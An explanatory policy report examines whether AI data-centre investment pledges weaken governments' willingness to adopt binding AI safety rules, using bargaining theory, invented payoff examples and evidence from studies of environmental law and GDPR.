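# Investment pledges and the bargaining power of states over AI safety regulation

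## What an investment pledge is and which AI safety rules are at stake

An investment pledge is a company's public statement that it will spend a given sum in a given place. In artificial intelligence, the money usually goes to data centres, which house the specialised chips used to train and run models, and sometimes to laboratories or chip factories. Governments want this investment because they expect it to bring jobs, tax revenue and computing power. Many of the same governments are also deciding whether to place legal duties on AI developers to prevent serious harm, and the companies making the pledges are often the ones that would have to comply.

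The sums are very large. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For the whole of 2026 the four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. Amazon's share is about $220 billion and Microsoft's about $170 billion, figures that Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also reports. (Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon's total also covers its retail business.)

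Those are worldwide totals of money that companies have spent or expect to spend within the year, whereas governments mostly compete over announcements of future investment. According to the *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body that tracks foreign investment, companies announced almost $350 billion of new cross-border projects in AI infrastructure and related technologies in 2025, up from less than $50 billion in 2020. UNCTAD cautions that these figures are estimates of future spending, "not actual financial flows in the reporting year". Companies may later delay, shrink or cancel the projects.

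### From announcement to operation

A data centre project passes through roughly six stages: announcement, memorandum of understanding, land and grid connection, permit, construction and operation. The order varies, and some projects skip the memorandum.

When a company announces an investment, it has usually promised nothing that a government could enforce. A listed company has a duty not to mislead its shareholders, but it does not owe that duty to the host country. The announcement still has an immediate political effect, because a single project can greatly increase a country's total for announced foreign investment. UNCTAD estimates that one data centre project by the Chinese company ByteDance accounted for about $41 billion of the roughly $69 billion in new foreign projects announced in Brazil in 2025.

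A memorandum of understanding often adds little legal force, though it looks more solid because both sides sign it. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* describes itself as "voluntary, not legally binding" and leaves future purchasing decisions open. Such a document does create a working relationship, and some embarrassment for whichever side withdraws.

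A developer first spends money, though often not much, when it secures land and a grid connection. In Great Britain, the queue for large new electricity connections grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. Some 315 data centre projects account for about 73 gigawatts of the queue, while the country's total peak demand is 45 gigawatts. These figures come from *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the British energy regulator Ofgem, which describes a place in the queue as cheap to hold and "an option, but not an obligation" to build.

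Many of the developers in the queue never mean to build anything. Land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so some firms collect sites and need to sell only one or two to make a return. Others apply for several sites because they expect some to fail. Ofgem has proposed that developers of data centres above 40 megawatts put up a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which they would forfeit if they dropped out. For a 100-megawatt site, the deposit would be about £24 million to £71 million, compared with about £950 million to build the site at Ofgem's average cost. Ofgem would also require evidence of progress, such as a credible customer and orders for electrical equipment.

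Something close to this has already happened in Ohio. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered the local electricity company, AEP Ohio, to write special terms for data centres. Under those terms, as AEP describes them, large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. When developers had to make that commitment, the demand on AEP Ohio's books fell by about four fifths, from 30,000 megawatts to about 5,700, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The company took this as proof that its terms had filtered out speculative projects, but the Ohio Manufacturers' Association replied that the first figure had been inflated from the start.

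The power contract is therefore often the first large obligation a company takes on. AEP, the parent company, distinguishes a letter of agreement, which covers only the engineering and equipment needed to connect the customer, from an electric service agreement, which generally obliges the customer to buy a minimum amount of energy over several years. Both are binding contracts with the utility, and neither gives the government a right to insist that the data centre opens.

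A permit allows a company to build but does not require it to. Local residents can also stop a project at the permit stage. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 American projects, worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 as local opposition spread (Fortune, 2026).

Most of the money is spent during construction and fitting-out. Fitzgerald records that in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of technical infrastructure spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty. This split matters for bargaining because a company cannot move a building but can decide late where to send the chips, and it decides again whether to refill the building each time the equipment wears out. At the end of that quarter,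 Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which bind it to its suppliers of equipment and energy, but a contract for chips need not tie it to any particular country.

The announced sum may not all be the company's own money either. Meta has committed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029.

It takes two to three years or more to get permits and power for a large AI data centre and build it, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), and only a small share of the projects announced in 2025 are rated highly likely to go ahead. The research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the large data centres due to open in 2026 to be late. Of the 16 gigawatts that developers had planned for the year, only 5 were under construction when Latitude Media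 covered the findings in *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis objected that Sightline had probably tracked large, publicly announced projects, many of them by inexperienced developers, and that its numbers are a poor guide to American data centre construction as a whole. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to predict a collapse in building. But governments bargain over these same large, publicly announced projects. A minister deciding this year whether to introduce an AI bill will usually be weighing it against projects that nobody is yet obliged to build.

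### What governments offer

Tax relief is the most familiar inducement. It can be an exemption from sales tax on servers, a lower property tax or faster write-offs against profit. A 2026 Colorado bill proposed tax incentives for data centres, according to a survey of state legislation by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry.

Access to electricity may now be worth more to a developer than tax relief, because so many projects are delayed waiting for a grid connection. The UK government plans to give key projects priority in the grid queue, and it has created AI Growth Zones, where it promises to speed up data centre building. Governments can also supply public land or shorten the planning process. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for AI data centres (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

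Governments can also offer public contracts and a copyright exception, two inducements that have less to do with buildings. A government that buys cloud services or AI models for its offices, schools and hospitals is a very large customer. The copyright exception lets developers copy books, music and news articles to train models without asking the owners or paying them.

Tax relief reduces public revenue, priority on the grid makes other customers wait longer, and a copyright exception takes income from authors. UNCTAD advises developing countries not to compete through large subsidies, which many of them could not sustain. A light safety rule, or a bill the government never introduces, costs the treasury nothing at the time. It also leaves little trace, so it is hard to know whether a government has offered it.

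A government can make a permit, subsidy or public contract depend on duties that the investor accepts, such as creating a certain number of jobs or repaying the subsidy if the project fails. This is called conditionality. In principle, those duties could include safety testing.

### What a binding safety rule requires

A binding safety rule is a legal duty on AI developers or users, enforceable by penalty, that aims to prevent serious harm. Such harms include an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or acting outside its developer's control. The rules usually focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Four duties appear repeatedly in these rules.

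The first is testing before release. The developer or an outside body checks whether a new model has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. A weak version only requires the developer to run the tests and keep a record, while a strong version forbids release if the results are bad.

Incident reporting rules apply later and require the developer to tell an authority, within a fixed time, about events such as the theft of a model or serious harm that a model has caused. Without these rules, regulators depend on journalists or the company's goodwill to learn of such events.

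A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which abilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do if a model shows them. The law may require developers to publish a framework and may punish those that don't follow theirs. The last duty is to withdraw a model or stop running it when an authority orders the developer to do so.

These duties differ greatly in how much they cost a company. Several leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring one changes little for them beyond adding a penalty for noncompliance. An order to halt could take a product with billions of dollars in sales off the market. When a government weakens a bill, the effect therefore depends heavily on which duty it drops.

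Voluntary commitments can cover the same subjects in nearly the same words. In 2023 the G7 group of large democracies asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity, but a company that ignores the code faces no penalty. Voluntary promises can also lapse without a vote. Kraus gives the example of a 2024 pledge by leading AI companies to protect elections from AI misuse, which expired at the end of that year with no replacement. The declaration that some 91 countries endorsed at the New Delhi AI summit in 2026 is less demanding still. An analyst at the policy institute CEPA judges that it creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

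The same disputes also involve several other kinds of law. Privacy law governs the use of personal data, copyright law governs the use of creative work, and discrimination law covers unfair treatment by automated decisions, for instance in hiring. Energy and planning rules govern data centres. Politicians and companies often group all of these together when they complain about "AI regulation". When US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit in 2025, his targets included the European Union's privacy law and its law on online platforms.

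These laws may be just as important as safety rules, but a government that relaxes copyright law to attract a laboratory while keeping its testing requirements has not weakened its safety rules. Counting every concession as a retreat on safety would make pledges look far more powerful than they are.

### Rules about places and rules about markets

A location-bound rule applies because an activity takes place in a territory, while a market-access rule applies because a product is sold or used there, wherever the company made it.

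Suppose a country requires data centres to pay for new power stations and developers to test any frontier model sold to its residents. A company that dislikes both rules builds its data centre across the border. It then avoids the energy rule, but the testing duty still applies because its model reaches customers in the first country over the internet. To avoid that duty, it would have to stop selling there and give up the revenue.

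A threat to build elsewhere makes obvious sense against an energy rule but much less sense against a testing duty on products, because moving the building does not change that duty. A company may still make the threat, and hold back investment, to punish a government or warn others. The government may give way because it wants the data centre, even if the threat is illogical. But moving has drawbacks for the company too. UNCTAD points out that data centres are often close to the markets they serve, partly because distance slows the service and partly because some laws require companies to keep data in the country.

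The two types of rule are not completely separate. If a safety law applied to training models within a country, a company could avoid it by training abroad. A market-access rule may miss a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. A regulator can order a data centre in its own country to switch off a model, but if the model runs abroad, the regulator can usually do no more than bar it from the local market.

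### The causal question

The question is whether investment pledges make governments less willing to adopt binding safety rules than they would have been without the pledges. If a government welcomed a data centre and then dropped a bill, that alone doesn't show that the pledge had an influence, because a government that cares mainly about growth might have done both anyway. Companies might also pledge investment in places because the rules there are already light.

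Governments may also oppose AI rules to protect a domestic company. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose AI models, although France had proposed such rules about 18 months earlier. Kraus connects the reversal to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company that the government hoped would succeed. This motive differs from fear of losing a foreign investor, even if the result looks the same.

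Governments that have reached different decisions offer the best chance of telling these explanations apart, provided that the comparison covers the same six points for each:

1. What did companies pledge, and how firmly? The stage that a project had reached matters here as much as the sum.
2. Which rule was at stake? It may be a safety rule or something else, and it may apply to a place or to a market.
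3. What came first? A pledge that arrived after the government had already dropped a bill cannot have caused the decision, though the hope of a pledge might have.
4. What reasons did ministers and companies give? Ministers seldom admit to giving way, so silence about investment proves little, while an open admission counts for more.
5. What else could explain the outcome? Candidates include an election, pressure from another government, lobbying by domestic firms and real doubts about whether the rule would work.
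6. What did investors do afterwards? If a government legislated and the companies built anyway, any threat to leave was probably weaker than it sounded.

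## How states and investors bargain: the main theories and a worked example

Economists and political scientists have several theories about what happens when a government wants an investment and the investor dislikes one of its rules. They developed these theories with suburbs, polluting factories, mines and cars in mind, so some of each theory's assumptions fit AI well and others fit badly.

### Competition as discipline

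The most favourable view of competition between governments goes back to Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Tiebout asked how a government could find out what residents would pay for schools, parks and police when each has a reason to understate it and let the others pay. He argued that people show this by moving. One family picks a suburb with expensive schools, another picks one with a municipal golf course, and a city manager who charges more than similar towns for the same services soon loses his job.

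The model has seven assumptions. Residents can move freely, they know what every community offers, and they have many communities to choose from. They live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. A community's services neither help nor harm its neighbours. Each community has an ideal size, because some resource, such as its beach, is limited, and it tries to grow or shrink to reach that size.

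In Tiebout's model households move, but in a bargain over data centres the movers are companies, which don't necessarily want the same rules as the people who would suffer the harm. Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, studied competition for business investment. In their model, local officials set a tax on mobile capital and a standard for local environmental quality, and wages rise when capital comes in. If the workers in each place are identical and decide by majority vote, they choose a zero tax and an efficient standard, at which a slightly cleaner environment would be worth exactly what it would cost them. Competition does no damage in this case because the voters who earn the wages also live with the pollution.

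The result does not hold when residents differ from one another or when officials tax capital. The tax matters more here. If each new factory brings in more revenue than it costs the town, officials have a reason to loosen the environmental standard to attract another. Governments want data centres partly for the tax revenue, so many governments are probably in this position.

The assumption that neighbours are unaffected is the hardest to defend for AI. It roughly holds for the noise from a data centre's cooling fans, since the people who hear it can vote against it, but not for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the victims could live anywhere. Tiebout accepted that large effects on neighbours might call for "some form of integration", and gave law enforcement as an example, where the FBI handles what local police cannot. Someone who agrees with him could consistently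 want states to compete over planning rules and grid access while a larger authority makes the rules for frontier models.

### When a threat to leave is credible

Competition can discipline or weaken a government only if the company might really go elsewhere. The following example uses invented numbers, all in millions of dollars a year.

A company plans a data centre in a country called Northland. The site is worth 100 more to it than the next-best site, in Southland, because Northland has cheaper power and can connect it sooner. Building in Southland is the company's outside option, meaning its best alternative if it makes no deal with Northland. The company also earns 400 from selling AI services to customers in Northland, wherever it builds the data centre.

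Northland now proposes a location-bound safety rule, which covers models trained or run on its territory. If the rule costs the company 30, moving to Southland would save 30 but give up the Northland site's advantage of 100. The company would be 70 worse off, so its threat to leave is not credible. If the rule costs 150, moving would leave the company 50 better off, and the threat is credible. The company leaves when the rule costs more than the site's advantage is worth.

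Suppose Northland instead writes the duty as a market-access rule covering any model that a developer sells to its residents. The company's yearly payoffs, compared with leaving Northland altogether, are then as follows.

| What the company does (invented figures, $ million a year) | Location-bound rule costing 30 | Location-bound rule costing 150 | Market-access rule costing 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
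| Builds in Northland and sells there | 470 | 350 | 350 |
| Builds in Southland and sells in Northland | 400 | 400 | 250 |
| Builds in Northland but does not sell there | 70 | −50 | 100 |
| Builds in Southland and does not sell in Northland | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the market-access rule the company pays the 150 wherever it builds, as long as it sells in Northland. Moving the data centre just throws away 100. A stricter rule doesn't change this. If compliance cost more than 400, the company would stop selling in Northland, but it could still run the data centre there for customers abroad. (The site would lose some of its value if the company had chosen it to be near Northland's customers.)

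A company might still threaten to move for reasons that have little to do with the cost of this rule. One is to deter other countries from copying Northland. If two other countries would otherwise adopt the rule, at a cost to the company of 150 each, then giving up 100 to deter them saves 300. This works only if the threat or move does deter those governments, and meanwhile a competitor may take the cheap power in Northland.

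The company may also be bluffing. It knows roughly what the site is worth to it, but the government doesn't, so a minister can't easily tell whether the site advantage is 100 or 10.

### What the government stands to lose

Suppose the data centre is worth 60 to Northland in tax revenue and jobs, and the rule is worth 20 to it in harm avoided. If the project is certain and the company's threat to leave is credible, Northland does better to drop the rule. If it instead kept the rule and gave the company 50 in tax relief, just enough to make it stay, Northland would end up with 30 rather than 60. In purely financial terms, weak regulation can therefore be the cheapest way for a government to attract investment.

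The company may not build, however. If the chance that it will is one in four, the expected loss is only 15, and Northland should keep the rule. With these numbers, it should give up the rule only if the chance is better than one in three.

Even this overstates the loss, which depends on how much the rule lowers the chance of construction. If the project has a 25% chance without the rule and a 15% chance with it, the rule costs Northland only 6. If the project would have failed anyway for lack of a grid connection, the rule costs Northland nothing.

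Northland has an outside option too, if another developer would take the site. If a second developer would bring in 45, Northland loses 15 rather than 60 when the first one leaves. The long queue for grid connections in Great Britain suggests that some governments have other bidders, although many developers in the queue do not intend to build.

Discounting a pledge is a good way to work out what a government should do, but a less reliable way to predict what it will do. Ministers may not do this calculation, or may use different numbers. An announcement brings good headlines immediately, even if the project is never built, and the minister may have left office by the time it fails. A safety rule that works brings no headlines, because the disaster it prevents doesn't happen.

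### The race to the bottom

So far only Northland has made any choices. In a race to the bottom, each government weakens its rules because it fears that the other will.

Now suppose the two countries' sites are equally good. One project is worth 60 to the country that gets it. The company prefers the country with the weaker rule, and if the rules are the same, each country has an even chance, worth 30. A strong location-bound rule in either country avoids harm worth 20 at home and 20 in the other country. In each cell of the table, Northland's payoff comes first.

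| Invented figures, $ million a year | Southland keeps a strong rule | Southland weakens its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Northland keeps a strong rule | 70, 70 | 20, 80 |
| Northland weakens its rule | 80, 20 | 30, 30 |

When both rules are strong, each country gets 40 in avoided harm and 30 from its chance at the project. If Northland alone weakens its rule, it wins the project outright and still gets 20 in avoided harm from Southland's rule, for a total of 80. Northland gains 10 by weakening its rule whatever Southland does, and Southland has the same incentive. Both therefore weaken their rules and get 30 each, although both would prefer the 70 they would get by keeping them strong. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

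The countries race to weaken their rules largely because some of the harm falls across the border. If all 40 of the benefit from a country's rule stayed at home, a country that weakened its rule alone would get 60 instead of 70, so neither would do it. With these numbers, a project worth more than 80 would still start the race.

A common rule solves the problem if countries follow it. Each country then gets 70 but could gain another 10 by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than 10. It also needs to include every country with a comparable site. If a third country stays out and takes the project, Northland and Southland get 40 each.

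Unequal sites can have the same effect without any agreement. If Northland again has its advantage of 100 and the rule costs the company 30, the company builds in Northland whatever the two governments decide. Southland can't win the project by weakening its rule, and Northland doesn't need to weaken its own, so both do better with strong rules. Northland could raise the cost of its rule up to 100 before it risked losing the project.

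A market-access rule removes the temptation even when the sites are equal, because weakening it doesn't attract the data centre.

The race to the bottom should therefore be worst among countries that offer investors much the same thing and whose rules apply to activity on their own soil. A country with cheap electricity that few others can offer should be able to resist pressure to weaken its rules. If it still weakens a rule about products, the race to the bottom is a poor explanation, unless its ministers misunderstood their bargaining position.

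Some accounts of AI policy describe a world close to the bottom right of the table. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most states worry more about regulating too much than too little because they fear innovation will go elsewhere. In its view, the states with the most leverage over AI are the least interested in regulating it, and vice versa. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, likewise argues that middle powers are no longer keen on strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology.

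That anxiety is partly about losing access to AI models, which is a separate risk because a country that loses a data centre can still buy the models that run in it. A country that fears losing the models is in a weaker bargaining position, and how much weaker depends largely on the size of its market.

### The leverage of large markets

Competition between governments can also make rules stricter. In the 1990s, the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. California limited car emissions more tightly than the rest of the United States. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, so they built cleaner cars, which gave them less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere.

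Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described a Brussels effect, in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because making one version of a product costs less than making two. She gives five conditions for it. The market must be too large to abandon, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must also protect people who can't easily move away, which is usually true of consumers. Finally, making a separate version for that market must be impractical for the company.

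In the worked example, Northland's market is worth 400 to the company, so the company would accept costly rules to keep selling there. In a small country where sales bring in only 20, it would rather withdraw its product than pay 30 to comply. Its threat to stop selling there would be credible, even though a threat to move a data centre over the same rule would make no sense.

A small country loses much less leverage by copying a strict rule from a large market than by inventing its own. If a developer already tests its models to satisfy the large market, an identical rule in the small country adds almost nothing to the developer's costs. Just Security calls it rational for smaller jurisdictions to hold back from regulating, since they have to take their rules from others anyway, but copying a large market's strict rule is also a way of taking rules from others.

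How far a rule spreads depends on what it requires. Tests for dangerous abilities apply to the model itself, so if a developer tests a model for European customers and fixes the problems it finds, people elsewhere benefit too. A developer can much more easily limit a warning notice to one market. It can also release a model late in a strict market, or not at all.

Chatham House judges that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Governments that might have copied European rules have turned away from hard regulation, or towards closer relations with the United States or China. This is good evidence that few governments are copying the EU's law, but weaker evidence about companies, which could follow European rules worldwide even if no other government adopted them.

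### Power without threats

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in every democracy with a market economy. In his theory, companies can influence governments without threatening them. Blokland sets out the reasoning in *Politics is no Match for Business*. Voters judge governments by jobs, prices and growth, which depend largely on companies' decisions. A government can't order a company to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Any official who understands this will defer to business, and "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

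Lindblom took the argument further in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". In *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, Farrelly (2007) explains Lindblom's view that many reforms bring their own punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Companies don't have to intend this, because it happens when each one finds that an investment is no longer profitable. The prospect of punishment limits change but doesn't prevent it entirely.

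For AI, the theory suggests that officials may quietly abandon a safety bill before any company objects to it, or soften a rule to attract pledges that nobody has made yet. The record would then contain no exit threat, and researchers could learn very little from the order of events.

Lindblom's theory is hard to test because a supporter can read lobbying as a use of corporate power and silence as a sign that the company had no need to lobby. A fairer test is to look for governments that depended on AI investment and legislated anyway, and then check whether they lost investment as a result.

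Lindblom never claimed that business always wins, and Blokland's main example shows some limits to its power. Tesla chose Brandenburg, a relatively poor German state, for a car factory costing about €5 billion. Ministers courted its chief executive, Elon Musk, and the project required clearing a forest and moving a railway station. But the environmental checks and public appeals continued. Tesla had planned to start production in July 2021, but it still had only provisional permits at the start of 2022 and opened the factory that March. The ministers' enthusiasm did not remove existing rules, which suggests that structural power may work better against proposed laws than against those already in force.

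The theory also depends on how investors would respond to a given rule. In the worked example, a rule costing 30 drives nobody away, so an official who drops it to save the data centre gains nothing. Officials are more likely to make this mistake if everyone around them believes that regulation drives investment away. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes an aggressive campaign to present AI regulation as an obstacle to innovation and state support for the industry as the proper alternative. If the campaign has worked, governments may be giving in to threats that no company would carry out.

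### After the company has built

The balance of power can also change over time. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon argued that an investor is strongest before it invests. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) describe how its assets become "hostages" once it has invested. The company can no longer move them elsewhere, so the government imposes new conditions, from higher taxes to seizing the assets. This is called the obsolescing bargain because the original bargain becomes obsolete.

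Eden (2000) places Vernon's idea in the natural resource sector, where it plausibly holds because a company can't move a copper mine. Factories are easier to move, and *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* found that the shift in bargaining power toward the host state is not inherent in manufacturing.

A data centre is somewhere in between. Suppose the company has finished its building in Northland, and replacing it in Southland would cost 90 a year. Leaving would now cost 190, which is the site's advantage of 100 plus the 90 for replacing the building. A location-bound rule costing 150 would have driven the company away before construction, but it no longer does. Vernon's theory therefore implies that Northland should welcome the investment first and regulate later.

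The company's bargaining position also depends on the age of its chips. Much of the money in a data centre goes on servers, which last only around six years. The company is weakest just after it has filled the building, because leaving would mean moving or replacing all of that equipment. Its position improves as the chips age. When they wear out, the company has to decide whether to buy new ones for Northland, and it may send them to Southland instead. It could do this gradually, without closing anything or making an announcement, and the government might not notice until much of the building was empty.

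The company does not recover all its leverage, because a replacement building would still cost money. But it may have more to offer than a refill. Many large sites grow in phases. If the company plans a second building in Northland, it has sunk nothing into that one yet. A rule that costs 150 per building keeps the first and loses the second. If the second building is also worth 60 to Northland, the government faces much the same choice as it did at the start. (It may be somewhat better placed, since the land and grid connection are already there and make the site more attractive.)

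As long as the largest technology companies keep raising their spending as fast as they did in 2026, a government nearly always has another phase of investment to lose, so the bargain may never become obsolete. If the investment boom ended, governments would have more power over the existing buildings, but those buildings would be worth less to everybody.

A building also gives a government more power over some rules than others. The government can raise the owner's property tax or electricity charges, and the owner will probably pay. The building adds little to the government's power to require testing of models that residents use, because that power comes from the owner's local customers. However, a government could use its control over the site to regulate the model by making the permit or power supply for the second building conditional on safety testing.

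### Would AI developers really move?

Companies have repeatedly warned governments that AI development will move to places with lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several of these warnings. OpenAI predicted in a March 2025 submission to the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would push development towards jurisdictions with little oversight. Anthropic wrote to the same consultation that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas". OpenAI also told the UK government that investment and talent would gather wherever the rules encouraged AI development.

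Anthropic's warning was about electricity and OpenAI's British submission was about copyright; neither was about safety rules. Both warnings make sense in the example. If Northland can't supply enough power, it loses its site advantage, whatever its safety rules are. If a country's copyright law forbids developers to copy books for training there, they can train their models abroad.

OpenAI's more general prediction is harder to defend. It applies to a safety rule on training, which a company can avoid in the same way, but not to a duty to test the models it sells in Northland. A company's real options under that duty are to withdraw from the market or delay its models, and both reduce its sales.

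Abiri, a law professor, disputes the warnings on different grounds. "Regulation Sacrifice" is his name for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that deregulation produces a lasting technological lead, that removing oversight makes developers meaningfully faster, and that arriving first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

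Abiri rejects all three. He argues that leads don't last, since the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one public ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A country that rushes therefore gains a few months before its rivals have the same dangerous capabilities.

The assumption about speed, which Abiri calls "low drag", bears most directly on relocation. China, supposedly the lenient alternative, has required security assessments before the public release of generative AI since 2023, and these delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. British financial firms that tested products in a "sandbox", under the regulator's supervision, got authorisation 40% faster than usual, and those that completed the testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Abiri also cites Bradford's argument that Europe's technology sector lags mainly because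 of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, immigration restrictions and rigid labour markets.

In terms of the example, Abiri argues that a sensible safety rule costs a company closer to 30 than to 150. It might even save the company money if clear rules replace unpredictable enforcement.

Some of his evidence is weak. The firms that completed the British testing may have been better to begin with. He also offers, as early data on AI regulation, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. That survey was about digital assets, a market that includes cryptocurrencies, so it can't support the claim that investment flows towards regulated AI markets. Abiri also accepts that bad rules can be very costly, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks especially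 hard. His more modest conclusion, that the design of a rule matters more than its existence, seems right.

The reply has a bigger gap. Abiri answers people who want to deregulate for national security, but a government may weaken its rules simply because it wants a data centre. Each country in the two-state table weakens its rule because it gets 10 more by doing so, whatever the other does. Neither believes in a lasting technological lead, so even if Abiri convinced both governments that the AI race is a mistake, they would still end up with 30 each.

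Settling a particular case would require knowing how much more the site is worth to the company than its next-best option, and how much the rule would cost the company. Neither the companies nor Abiri provides these figures, and a company has good reason to keep the first secret and exaggerate the second.

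## What studies of other industries found about investment and regulation

Researchers who study factories and start-ups rarely know what a site is worth to a company, so they compare places where a rule changed with places where it didn't, and look at what investors and other governments did next.

### Do rules move investment?

Early studies of American environmental law did not consistently find that strict rules drove industry away, partly because strictness is hard to measure. A state full of paper mills and refineries spends a lot on pollution control even if its rules are lax, so it can look both strict and attractive to polluters. Keller and Levinson (2002) addressed this by adjusting each state's pollution-control costs for its mix of industries and tracking the states over time. They found moderate evidence that higher costs discouraged foreign investment. When other economists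 reran the analysis with methods that assume less about the shape of the relationship between costs and investment, some of the results disappeared. The remaining effect was generally smaller and varied between states.

The best-known evidence of a large effect comes from the Clean Air Act. After Congress amended it in 1970, the federal government set limits for four air pollutants and decided each year whether each county met each limit. In a county that exceeded a limit, a polluting plant that wanted to expand had to install the best available equipment. From 1977, it also had to offset its new emissions with an equal or larger cut elsewhere in the county. The same plant would have faced much lighter rules in a county that met the limits.

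Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, matched these county ratings to 1.75 million manufacturing plant records from 1967 to 1987. He compared polluting plants with clean ones in the same county, so that a local recession would not look like an effect of the law. He also compared each plant's growth in years when its county failed with its growth in years when the county passed.

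Over the first 15 years, the counties that failed lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to those that passed, or 3.4% of all manufacturing employment. The margin of error is wide, from about 118,000 jobs to more than a million. Greenstone also estimated that these counties lost $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output, but the ranges for both include zero, so his evidence is much firmer for jobs than for investment.

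Greenstone's figures measure losses in strict counties relative to lenient ones, so they can overstate the true loss. If a plant with 100 workers moves from a strict county to a lenient one, the first county loses 100 jobs and the second gains 100. The gap between them grows by 200, although the country has lost no jobs. Greenstone accepts that if all the lost activity had moved between counties, his figures would be twice the true loss in the strict ones. He doubts that it all moved, because steel and paper mills are expensive to relocate and a lenient county could become strict the next year. But he can't tell from his data how much of the lost activity went abroad.

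The strict rules affected existing plants as well as where new factories were built. Greenstone found that plants that stayed open grew more slowly under them. A government that counts only closures and cancelled projects would miss this loss. The AI equivalent would be a company that keeps its data centre but sends the next generation of chips to another country.

All of this concerns location-bound rules. The closest parallel for a rule about products is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, adopted in April 2016 and enforced from May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares funding for young technology companies in the EU with funding in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law. The final version uses deals from January 2014 to April 2019.

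*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* found that the number of deals a month in the EU fell 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied more on data and 30% for those less than three years old. It was larger in the first six months of enforcement than in the next six. The article itself reports that most of the fall came after enforcement began rather than after the EU adopted the law. The exception was investors in consumer products, who had already cut back before 2018.

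These figures have the same weakness as Greenstone's, because an investor who switches from a start-up in Berlin to one in Boston widens the gap twice, by lowering investment in Europe and raising it in the United States. The comparison with countries other than the United States gave similar results, which makes it less likely that an American boom explains the whole gap. But the data stop less than a year after enforcement began, so they can't show whether the loss was permanent.

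The GDPR result is a problem for the theory that a company gains nothing by moving away from a market-access rule. The law applies equally to American and European start-ups with European users, yet European start-ups lost ground. A likely reason is that young companies usually find their first customers at home, so an American founder, unlike a European one, can ignore Europe for a few years. This matters much less for a large AI developer that sells everywhere from the start. It could matter a good deal for a smaller European developer such as Mistral, and a government that wants to protect one has some evidence to support its case.

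In a follow-up paper on foreign investment, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries that were more and less exposed to data rules, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. Comparing industries as well as regions removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups alike, such as a weak economy. In the exposed European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to less exposed industries. American investors also led fewer of the deals they joined. The law seems to have made it less attractive to assess and supervise a European company from across the Atlantic, which is a disadvantage even when the company raises the money elsewhere.

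No study has yet identified the causal effect of an AI law on AI investment. The laws are very new, and they took effect during a spending boom that would hide a moderate loss of investment. A more lasting problem is that a handful of companies make most of the large investments in AI infrastructure, whereas Jia and his co-authors could average over many small deals. When a single ByteDance project can account for well over half of the foreign investment announced in Brazil in a year, no statistical method can separate the effect of a new law from one company's change of plan.

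Greenstone and the GDPR studies show that regulation can move investment, sometimes by a lot. Neither is enough to judge whether the rules were a mistake, because neither measures the benefits. For example, air pollution fell faster in the counties with stricter rules, but Greenstone did not try to weigh that against the lost jobs.

### Do governments copy each other's weaker rules?

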